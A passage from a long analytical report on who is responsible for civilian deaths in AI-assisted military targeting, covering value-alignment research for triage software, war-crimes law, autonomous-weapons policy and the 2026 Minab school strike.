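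The retired general David Deptula argues that a limit of zero civilian deaths lengthens a war and gives a group like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Another former official told BuzzFeed News that once a President announces such a policy, enemy fighters will never travel without a woman in the front seat and a child in the back. Neither is an argument against having a limit, but the second is a reason to keep it secret during the fighting.

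Requiring higher approval does not guarantee a second judgement either. When Gersten was a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for authority to risk 15 deaths. By Gersten's account, Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best. The calls meant that a senior officer could be held to account, but Austin's approval looks like a formality if he always gave it. Gersten may, however, have called only about strong cases. Checking this would require comparing the requests he made with those he decided not to make.

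Decisions are more at risk of becoming routine below the cut-off, where nobody has to ask for approval. A force could reduce this risk by making officers explain a sample of ordinary strikes, and by adding up expected deaths over a week so that many small strikes trigger the same review as one large one.

### Learning values from choices

A commander might not need to name any numbers if software could infer her values from her decisions. DARPA, the American defence research agency, has been testing this idea since 2022 in a programme called In the Moment. DARPA (2022) planned to give trusted people hard scenarios, measure the attributes behind their decisions, and see whether an algorithm decided in the same way. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the algorithm. The programme aims to build software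 that can decide with people off the loop when experts disagree and there is no right answer.

The first phase was about battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers measure an attribute such as the priority a medic gives to saving the most lives. The medic fills in psychological questionnaires and then chooses what to do in a series of scenarios. One scenario shows two casualties and offers five courses of action. She scores high on the attribute if she keeps choosing patients who are likely to survive over the most badly injured.

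Cohn and colleagues first tried to describe each person with a single number. Even when they had designed the software's decisions to match a person perfectly, the alignment score usually came out between 0.3 and 0.5, on a scale that went up to 1. They therefore switched to describing each person by a probability distribution, which shows how her choices vary from case to case. They compare her distribution with the software's using a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence:

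divergence = H(M) − ½ × [H(P) + H(Q)]

P is the person's pattern of choices, Q is the software's, M is the average of the two, and H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Douer and Meyer use. The divergence ranges from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with nothing in common. In a simplified case, a medic chooses the option that saves the most lives in 80 per cent of scenarios and the software chooses it in 50 per cent. M is then 65 per cent, and the divergence is 0.93 − ½ × (0.72 + 1), or about 0.07.

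The medic and the software can have a low divergence and still disagree about particular patients. If each makes an exception in 20 of 100 scenarios, the divergence is 0, even if the two sets of 20 don't overlap and they disagree in 40 scenarios. This matters a good deal for responsibility, because a medic could reasonably say that she would never have made the software's exceptions.

In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) tested language models on 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert (whether a patient deserves help). They described one attribute to a model and told it to value that attribute highly or hardly at all. The best model, a version of Llama 2, scored 84.3 out of 100 for choosing the matching option, up from 43.8 without instructions. These models are now old, and each test concerned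 only one attribute, so the tests measured a model's ability to follow a stated value more than its ability to balance several.

*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, from the software company Kitware, describes later work in which a language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a calculation then picks the option closest to the person's target. This resembles the division of labour that DeWees and colleagues propose, and it has the same weak point. Although the person sets the target, the model's ratings determine what counts as merit or fairness in a particular case.

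The results on trust are mixed:

- In a trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust.
- In their next study, alignment predicted trust for the attribute of saving the most lives but not for patients' later quality of life. Both predicted trust after the researchers rescored the same data with a method they had developed in response to the weak result, so this needs confirming with new participants.
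- Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, tested 263 civilians with no medical training. The odds of higher trust were 1.87 times as great when the software made the same choice as the participant.
- McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, tested 64 military medical staff. The correlation between alignment and trust was about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust. But when participants had to choose between software matched to them and an unmatched version, they delegated to the matched version 85 per cent of the time.

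The last figure equals the target that Kitware says DARPA set for the second phase. That phase began in April 2025 and moved the work to cybersecurity. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because participants could not refuse both systems or ask for a human.

People may also trust software because it shares their faults. McVay and colleagues measured, among other attributes, how far medics favour casualties from their own unit. *ALIGN* (2025), a paper about a similar system, gives the example of a thief and a person who was hurt trying to stop him. The ordinary model treats the thief first, because his injuries are worse. When set to value moral desert highly, it treats the other person first, because he has more "moral merit". For wounded soldiers, the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment.

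A medic who had to write down "my own unit counts double" would probably notice that something was wrong. If software learns that preference from her choices without telling her, she may never know, and it is hard to say that she decided it. An armed force that used inferred values would at least have to show them to her in plain words and ask whether she endorses them. Using inferred values to plan attacks raises a further difficulty, because triage software divides help among people the medic wants to save, while a commander's trade-offs include people the attack will endanger.

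### When the situation changes

The military advantage of an attack depends on when it happens. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal at noon, when an enemy column is about to cross it, and almost nothing at six, after the column has crossed. A commander who fixed the bridge's value at 100 points in the morning would authorise a pointless attack in the evening.

She could attach conditions to the number, for example that the bridge has value only while the column is on the far bank. But ten true-or-false facts produce 1,024 possible situations. She can ignore most of them, but the one that causes trouble may depend on an eleventh fact nobody thought of, such as a truce signed that afternoon.

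A better solution is for the weights to expire. American forces could set a different cut-off value for each stage of a conflict, and a commander could set weights for one kind of target, in one area, for six hours. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* supports such narrow delegation. It argues that trusting a system with whatever problem arises requires a nearly perfect match of values and complete trust in the system's beliefs, conditions that are rare in practice. A commander also has fewer possibilities to foresee when the task is narrower.

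### Goods without a common scale

Even if nothing changes, there may be no correct number. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, hold that certain pairs of goods are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal.

A small change to the target can test whether a commander's judgement fits fixed values for lives and targets. Suppose an attack would destroy a radar and kill one shepherd, and the commander, after careful thought, is torn. If the radar and the shepherd's life each have a number, the two numbers must be equal. She then learns that the attack would also destroy a supply truck parked beside the radar. The attack now has slightly more military value, so by those numbers she should clearly favour it. If she is just as torn as before, no pair of numbers describes her judgement.

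Most people would probably be just as torn. The commander's choice will imply a limit on the weight anyway, as DeWees and colleagues could reply, but choosing under pressure doesn't show that she had an exact weight beforehand. She may have decided on the weight only when she chose, and a machine that applies a made-up number would make that decision for her.

The commander could give a range. In the headquarters example, striking now beats waiting if a death counts for less than about 8.6 points. If her range is 5 to 10 points, some weights favour each option, and the software should refer the choice to her. If her range is 10 to 20, every weight favours waiting, and the software can wait without asking. Her uncertainty therefore limits what the software may do alone. An autonomous weapon that has lost contact cannot refer the choice to her, so it would need a default. This should normally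 be to hold fire, although the commander would have to answer for any resulting harm to her own side.

### Answers that depend on the wording

People also answer the same question differently when it is worded differently. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72 per cent took the certain option. A second group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22 per cent took the certain option, although it meant the same number of deaths as the first group's.

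A staff officer could unintentionally affect a commander's weights in the same way by asking how many civilian deaths she would accept to destroy a rocket launcher, or how many of her soldiers' lives she would give up to avoid those deaths. She might defend either answer, and the machine would apply the one she gave.

Developers can ask the commander the question both ways and show her the difference. If her answers give a weight of 5 in one version and 10 in the other, she can think again or record a range. This takes time. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile would need 30 to 50 questions per person for each scenario, more than they could ask in their own experiments. Commanders could do most of this work in training, but a weight from training is older and less suited to the battle.

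Unstable preferences weaken the claim that a written weight simply records what the commander values. They don't justify relying on judgement in the moment instead, since the wording of a briefing can sway that too. Before anyone holds her fully responsible for the weight, she should at least have tested it on hypothetical choices, as DeWees and colleagues suggest.

### Systematic killing

The political theorist Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who studies the ethics of war, object to the whole approach. In work published in 2023, they dispute the idea that autonomous weapons would be morally better because they kill without anger or fear. They argue that systematic killing has a dark history, and that it encourages those who kill to think less of the people they target and weakens their own moral agency. Choosing better weights for lives and targets would not answer this objection, because it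 concerns how killing by procedure affects the people who do it.

The reports about Lavender fit the objection closely. Officers worked through a long list under a general approval, and Nordot quotes sources who said they treated the software's output "as if it were a human decision". The drone team's remark about staying under 10 deaths also fits. In both cases, someone seems to have stopped asking whether this particular target was worth these deaths.

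Commanders made the same trade-offs before anyone wrote them down, and leaving them unwritten does not ensure restraint. A commander who accepts 4 deaths to destroy a truck on Monday but refuses to accept 3 to destroy a headquarters on Thursday has valued lives inconsistently, and if she never states a weight, nobody may notice, including her. Frightened or vengeful soldiers also kill people whom a procedure would have spared. If a systematic method would kill fewer bystanders, a force that rejected it to protect its officers' moral character would struggle to justify that choice to the families of those who died as a result.

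Renic and Schwarz could answer that restraint protects bystanders too, and that a force that loses it will gradually accept more deaths. A written number would at least make that increase visible. If the accepted figure for the same kind of target rises from 5 to 20 in a year, someone can ask who raised it and why. With unwritten judgement, the same change might show only in a count of the dead, if somebody made one.

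That check works only if people outside the chain of command can see the number. According to the Los Angeles Times article, American policy in 2016 was to tolerate the deaths of 112 Iraqi or Syrian civilians per American civilian. Readers can dispute that calculation, but they could not have done so if the cut-off values had stayed secret. A government that fears helping the enemy could show its current numbers to a parliamentary committee in private and publish them after the campaign.

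## What law and state policy require of a commander

Both a criminal court and a parliamentary committee would be interested in the weights and cut-offs that a commander set before an attack. The court would use them to work out what the commander knew and wanted, because proving most war crimes requires evidence of the accused's state of mind.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, the default rule is that a person is guilty only if she acted with intent and knowledge. She intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". Three of the statute's war crimes matter most for targeting: intentionally directing an attack at civilians, intentionally directing one at civilian objects, and launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly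 excessive harm to civilians.

In the example of the enemy headquarters that has become a clinic, an officer who attacks it knowing that it is a clinic commits a war crime. The officer who skipped the recent images because he wanted to go to bed does not, since he believes he is attacking a headquarters, though he may still be to blame for the deaths. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means that the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge, even if he could easily have avoided the mistake.

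Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk, is enough to make a commander guilty of a war crime. An officer is reckless if he thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a clinic has moved into a target building and attacks without checking. In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. Its judges held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians does so "wilfully", the word used in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in international conflicts. But in 2009, in the case against the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, judges at the International Criminal Court ruled that Article 30 of the court's statute excludes recklessness.

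The strict reading has some merit. Nearly every attack carries a known risk of error, and judges who assess that risk years later could treat honest decisions as crimes. But the strict reading also rewards officers for not investigating. An extra reconnaissance flight may reveal something that would make the attack criminal, and an officer who never orders the flight keeps his defence.

Targeting software makes the dispute more pressing because its error rate can be known. An officer who knows that 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong is aware of a one-in-ten risk of error each time he approves one. That risk is far below the near-certainty that Article 30 seems to require. Under the Galić standard, a court would ask whether he was justified in taking it, for example when a five-minute check would have removed most of the risk.

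The lawyer Marta Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), expects the law to focus less on intent and more on knowledge and risk as people increasingly supervise machines instead of attacking directly. The main question would then be whether the user could foresee and understand the risk of unintended harm. Bo says nobody has yet faced prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting, so this remains a prediction.

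A prosecutor would struggle to meet the strict standard even by looking at a whole campaign. A headquarters that authorised 200 releases of an unpredictable weapon could be almost certain that some of them would hit surrendering soldiers. But the prosecutor would still have to show that the headquarters directed an attack at people it knew were protected, when it intended every weapon to hit soldiers who were still fighting.

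National law can go further than the Rome Statute. American military law punishes dereliction of duty and some negligent killings, so a careless American officer could face a court-martial for a strike that the Rome Statute does not make a war crime. The International Criminal Court also has limited jurisdiction over American, Russian and Israeli officers because their countries have not joined it.

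### Excessive and clearly excessive

For disproportionate attacks, the rule that armed forces must follow is stricter than the crime for which an individual can go to prison.

| | Rule in Additional Protocol I | Crime in the Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian harm that counts | Harm that the attack may be expected to cause | Harm that the attacker knows the attack will cause |
| How great it must be | Excessive | Clearly excessive |
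| Compared with | The concrete and direct military advantage anticipated | The concrete and direct *overall* military advantage anticipated |

The word "overall" lets the accused count benefits elsewhere, as when a force bombs a bridge to mislead the enemy about where its troops will land. The statute lists this crime only for international armed conflicts, with no equivalent for civil wars.

Neither treaty gives a ratio of civilian deaths to military advantage. The judges in the Galić case asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Few people would call 4 expected deaths clearly excessive for an important headquarters, and most would readily call 20 clearly excessive for an empty truck. Competent officers might disagree about 12 deaths for the headquarters.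 A court could then find the attack unlawful but acquit the commander because the expected deaths were not clearly excessive.

### What a written trade-off can prove

The ICC's *Elements of Crimes*, which helps its judges interpret the statute, does not normally require the accused to have personally made the value judgement in a crime's definition, such as whether an act was "inhumane". A footnote makes an exception for disproportionate attacks, for which the accused must have made that judgement herself. Prosecutors therefore seem to need evidence that the commander weighed the deaths against the advantage and found them clearly excessive, which few commanders would admit.

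A written record of how a commander weighs military gain against civilian deaths could supply much of the evidence about her reasoning. Suppose she assigns 100 points to destroying a headquarters and subtracts 10 for each civilian death. The software estimates that an immediate strike has a 0.9 chance of success and would kill 12 civilians, so the strike scores 90 − 120 = −30, compared with 0 for not attacking. If she orders it anyway, the log shows that she saw the estimate and that, by her own weights, the deaths outweighed the gain. Her lawyer could reply that "outweighed" does not mean "clearly excessive", or that she had changed her mind about the weights. Without the log, a prosecutor would have to infer her reasoning from the fact that she attacked.

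The same kind of record can support a defence. In the earlier case of the false estimate, the software estimated 4 deaths when the evidence supported 12. The commander can show which figure she saw, how she weighed it, and that the immediate strike scored higher than waiting. Her legal responsibility depends on what she could reasonably expect, not on how many people died. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg applied a similar principle to the German general Lothar Rendulic, who had devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark because he mistakenly believed Soviet troops were pursuing him. The judges acquitted him on that charge because of how the situation had appeared to him at the time.

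The commander's defence is weaker if the record also contains a warning about the software. A note that it "may be less accurate in cities" would show only that she knew of some risk. But if the note said that the software detects only one in three civilians in crowded districts, she would have had reason to multiply its estimate of 4 deaths by 3, and could hardly claim afterwards that she had expected only 4.

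The *Elements of Crimes* is hard to apply when a commander's weights place callously little value on civilian lives. Suppose she assigns 20 points to destroying a truck and subtracts 1 for each civilian death, so that she would accept up to 20 deaths to destroy it. If the crime depends entirely on her own opinion, those weights are evidence in her defense, because they suggest she never thought 15 deaths excessive. But a footnote also has judges evaluate her opinion in light of the information she had. If that allows them to reject an opinion no reasonable commander could hold, the weights are strong evidence against her. This second reading is better, because the first would let commanders set their own legal limits on civilian deaths.

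A written trade-off also proves less about a particular attack than about a general policy. If a staff officer drafted the weights in January and the commander signed them along with forty other documents, the weights are poor evidence of what she thought about a strike in June. Investigators would also need a log of what was on her screen, and the armed force that holds the log may have reasons to keep it secret.

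### Why a machine is not a subordinate

A commander who orders an unlawful attack is responsible for her own act, and a prosecutor must prove her intent and knowledge in the usual way. Command responsibility, under Article 28, is for commanders who gave no such order. It has three main conditions:

1. Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime because she did not control them properly.
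2. She knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or were about to.
3. She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to report it to the authorities who could prosecute.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers crimes that a military commander "should have known" about, so a commander can be guilty through carelessness. This appeals to people who worry that no one would be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. If the weapon counted as a soldier, the officer who failed to supervise it could be liable for what it did.

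But Article 28 applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. A machine lacks the intent and knowledge that would make its act criminal, and the ICC can try only human beings. A commander also cannot report a machine to a prosecutor. The lawyer Alessandra Spadaro titled her 2023 article on the subject *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. An officer who releases a weapon is more naturally seen as the attacker than as the attacker's supervisor, although this is open to dispute. According to Bo, the lawyer Paola Gaeta thinks it is unclear whether an unlawful attack caused by a system failure counts as the user's act.

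Article 28 still applies to the people who use the machines. Suppose a colonel runs a unit whose officers approve software recommendations in seconds. If some of them knowingly approve strikes on civilians, and she should have noticed, she can be liable. If they are only careless, they have committed no war crime under the ICC's strict standard of intent, so she is not liable under Article 28, even if she was careless too.

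### Mistakes that nobody stands trial for

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, thinks that critics of autonomous weapons exaggerate this problem. In a 2023 article in the Harvard National Security Journal, he argued that war between humans already has the same gap. Someone who fires a normally reliable cruise missile without suspecting a fault is not a criminal if it malfunctions and kills civilians. A soldier who attacks a civilian vehicle genuinely believing it is an enemy tank is not a criminal either. Heller thinks autonomous weapons create a special problem only if their gap is larger than the one with human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller, because he thinks the machines will misidentify fewer targets.

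The American attacks on the Kunduz hospital and in Kabul support his account of how armed forces treat human error. At Kunduz, on 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship fired on the hospital for about half an hour. The crew meant to hit a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. According to the American military's investigation, the crew had taken off in a hurry without loading the no-strike list. The aircraft moved away to avoid a possible missile, and the coordinates it had received then pointed to an open field. The crew chose the nearest large building that fitted a verbal description. Before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody noticed that the site was on the no-strike list.

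The investigators found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but the armed forces took only administrative measures and prosecuted nobody. General Joseph Votel, then head of US Central Command, said people normally reserve the term "war crime" for intentional acts.

No one was punished for the drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. A team had followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing that its driver was preparing a bombing for Islamic State. He worked for an American aid organisation. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, attributed the deaths to errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs). Footage showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss.

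So Heller is right that impunity already exists without machines. The Kunduz case also shows that an armed force has options between treating an incident as a war crime and excusing it as an accident, since it can remove an officer from command without proving intent.

Bo accepts that the gap exists and that courts rarely try anyone for crimes in the conduct of hostilities, but she replied in the same journal that states should not treat this as inevitable. She suspects that the word "mistake" often hides failures that several people could have prevented. Both attacks fit that description. At Kunduz, one officer could have delayed the flight until the crew had its list, and another could have checked the coordinates.

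Bo also disputes the comparison between human and machine errors. Armed forces plan to combine people and machines, and a person's mistake may be the inevitable result of how others designed the system. Reliable figures on human targeting errors are lacking, so there is no baseline for judging the machines. Even good test results come from a sample of data and may not hold in the next war.

These objections leave Heller's claim about accuracy unproven but do not show that it is false. Whether the gap grows also depends on how one measures it. Suppose human crews make 20 mistaken strikes a year and inquiries find someone at fault for 5 of them. With software, the crews make 12 mistaken strikes, and inquiries find someone at fault for 1. The number of mistakes for which no one is found at fault falls from 15 to 11, which is progress by Heller's measure. But the share of mistakes for which someone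 is found at fault also falls, from 25 per cent to about 8 per cent. A state could welcome the drop in deaths and still have good reason to improve its inquiries.

Bo warns that courts may instead blame the nearest operator, making her a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures she had little control over. Bo wants the law to consider programmers and the officials who review new weapons as well as the operator. That would be fairer, but causation would be harder to prove, because a prosecutor would have to show that a programmer could have foreseen an error made years later in a particular strike.

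### American and Australian policy

Armed forces also set their own standards for commanders. The main American one is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. In 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, still cited the version of 25 January 2023 as current. That version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

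The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and it does not define "appropriate". This flexibility is partly deliberate, because a ship's missile defences and a weapon that seeks out vehicles on land need different kinds of supervision. As a result, those conducting an inquiry must decide afterwards how much judgement a commander should have used. The directive covers weapons, so software that only draws up target lists appears to fall largely outside it.

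Australia's Defence AI policy of March 2026 covers military AI more generally. It requires that uses of AI be lawful, follow values-based principles, and have controls proportionate to the risk. The Cove calls it the right policy but points out that neither the policy nor published Australian doctrine sets out how far a commander may rely on a machine's advice.

One article illustrates the problem with a scene set at 2.47 in the morning. An Australian commander receives a strike recommendation, with a confidence score of 0.94, from a model that an ally built. She has ninety seconds to decide, and her legal officer has thirty of them to advise her. She asks whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies, improvises a procedure, and approves the strike. The strike goes well, which the article attributes to luck.

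Although there is no standard for machine advice, a commander must still do what a reasonable commander would do to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive harm and take precautions. But she has no guidance on what a reasonable commander would do with a score of 0.94. She might refuse a sound recommendation because she fears an inquiry, or approve a bad one because her allies routinely do.

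The Cove proposes procedures that units could try at once:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and where its data came from, and the commander acknowledges each item.
- Staff flag any recommendation from a recently updated model or one with unknown training data.
- A second officer must approve riskier strikes.
- The legal officer asks whether the unit can verify the target independently of the AI.
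- After each strike, the unit reviews a record of the model, its score and the checks that people made.

These answers would be much better evidence than a signature. If the commander acknowledged that the model's training data was unknown, she could not later claim she was unaware of this. The legal officer would also ask what she would want to know if she had ten more seconds. If she answered "whether anyone lived upstairs" and then approved the strike, an investigator would ask why she had not waited. Commanders might learn to give safer answers, but truthful ones would show superiors where ninety seconds is too short.

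The procedures also take time. Reading out four items and acknowledging each could take thirty of the ninety seconds, and the scene allows another thirty for legal advice. A unit that adopts the procedures may have to approve fewer targets.

### Responsibility in the Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report*, the convention's group of government experts concluded in 2018 that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2019 states endorsed eleven guiding principles, under which humans retain this responsibility because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, called this undisputed.

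Under the principle of human responsibility, no one can excuse a lethal decision by saying that the machine did it. States with opposite views on regulation can accept this principle because it leaves open which person is responsible and what that person must have known.

The experts spent another three years on a more detailed text. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) is a draft under which states, parties to a conflict and individuals would remain responsible "at all times" for their decisions about autonomous weapons, throughout the weapon's life cycle. The draft also called for training for the "responsible chain of command" and measures against automation bias. When the experts met again in September 2026, Armenia welcomed a revised draft that kept human responsibility and a human chain of command, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations,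 *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). In another United Nations transcript, Peru praised the draft's recognition that accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

The group adopted its final report by consensus at the session that ended on 4 September. According to the transcript of a later preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that the report requires control and human judgement and includes measures on responsibility and accountability.

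But the late changes removed much of what an investigator would need. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version drops references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as to the weapons' design and development. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Under such a text, a commander can remain responsible in principle while using a weapon whose choices nobody can reconstruct.

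According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said before the report's adoption that the text creates no new legal obligations and that its references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing law. On that reading, the report would not change what a commander has to do.

The convention's review conference met from 16 November 2026 until the morning of 21 November. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, A News reported. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* adds that the conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate" in the mandate. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), but the convention works by consensus,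 and the United States, Israel and Russia were opposed.

The United States and Russia consider existing law sufficient. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, says both prefer national guidelines to a treaty, and that Washington wanted flexibility on human judgement. In a 2018 paper submitted to the talks, the United States also argued that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and so protect civilians. It has promoted voluntary standards, including a political declaration on military AI that 54 states had endorsed by the time of *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, a paper on how to apply the declaration. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose the form that control takes.

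This position is strong because the law already requires a commander to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid excessive harm, whatever weapon she uses. But it is weakened by letting a state choose its own form of control and then largely judge whether its officers exercised it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding instrument that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) recommended limiting the permitted weapons to targets that are military by nature. Under that limit, an autonomous weapon could attack a tank but not a school that troops are using as a barracks.

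Many other governments support a treaty. Austria told the preparatory meeting that states need legal clarity because many different national interpretations could undermine international law. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. With Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (2026), it called for a one-year mandate to negotiate, because armed forces may otherwise depend on these weapons before any rules exist.

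Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate it outside the convention, as states did with the ban on anti-personnel mines. The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* reported that In den Bosch mentioned this risk to Reuters in March. Such a treaty could be stronger because no opponent could block it, but it would not bind the commanders of states that stayed out.

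If a prohibition like the one the Red Cross proposes bound a commander, an inquiry could, without having to establish how many deaths she expected, ask whether she knowingly released a weapon designed to target people. The prohibition would not make reckless mistakes war crimes unless states also changed the mental element. The Geneva text concerns systems that can identify, select and engage targets, so it would not directly regulate software that only recommends targets for an officer to approve.

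## Tracing responsibility for the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the region, had prepared its targets with decision-support software of a kind that the Geneva text would not directly regulate. The strike is a useful test of the rival views because the people who reviewed the target seem to have believed that the building was military.

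### The school and the dead

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. The two were still less than 100 yards apart. By 2018, commercial images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

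There is no final count of the dead:

- A United Nations fact-finding mission put the number at more than 150, including about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).
- The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* also gives more than 150, but with at least 123 children.
- Iranian state media reported 168. The UN rights chief, Volker Türk, used the same figure in March, according to Gulf News' *UN demands ‘justice’ after Iran school strike*.
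- Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).

In a July letter to the American government, six independent UN experts passed on information that the dead were "almost all of them women and girls" (OHCHR, 2026). That conflicts with a detailed breakdown of 156 deaths, in which 73 of the 120 pupils were boys.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump has suggested that Iran was to blame, but American investigators seem to have concluded otherwise. Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), in which the Russian state news agency relays a CNN report, says that two phases of damage assessment confirmed American responsibility within a week. The New York Times reported the same preliminary finding in March. The UN mission also attributed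 the attack to American forces, so American responsibility is well established.

### How the school became a target

Accounts of the American planning process are less certain. The fullest, in the Los Angeles Times, relies on unnamed officials who took part in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and The New Indian Express give much the same account, but both summarise a Bloomberg investigation based on such officials, so they add little independent confirmation. The officials may also have had reasons to emphasise some failures over others.

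By their account, American intelligence had classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility years earlier, and nobody corrected the entry. One analyst reportedly noticed changes there in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting. Centcom officers later created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to the New York Times report that Human Rights Watch cites.

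In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and The New Indian Express reports that staff had only days to assess and approve them.

Centcom's staff entered the site, still under its old classification, into the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data and helps commanders plan operations and choose targets. The system's recommended targets for the first day included the school. Press reports say that Maven also incorporated Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, but it is unclear what part, if any, Claude played in this recommendation. Preparing such a list used to take hours, partly because staff had to check how each target served the aims of the operation. With Maven, much of that work took several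 minutes.

People as well as Maven had a part in choosing the school. The New Indian Express describes further reviews by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. But the officials say that confidence in the school's classification as military stayed high at every stage.

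A series of reviews gives much less protection when each reviewer relies on the one before. Suppose five reviewers each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a wrong classification. If each looks at separate evidence, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. If the first reviewer's conclusion goes into the file and the other four accept it, the chance is still 30 per cent.

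Civilian-harm specialists provided another check, which had become routine in recent years but was not mandatory. They would map a target's civilian surroundings, estimate who might be there and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. None of the specialists reviewed the Minab site. The officials attribute this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to keep the team out of the planning. They don't know whether a review would have caught the mistake.

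### What the inquiries have produced

The UN mission published its findings in September 2026. It had interviewed 73 witnesses and examined satellite images, videos and 75 documents from the Iranian government, according to its chair's statement in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). This evidence had to cover both the school strike and Iran's killing of protesters, and the mission could not enter the country.

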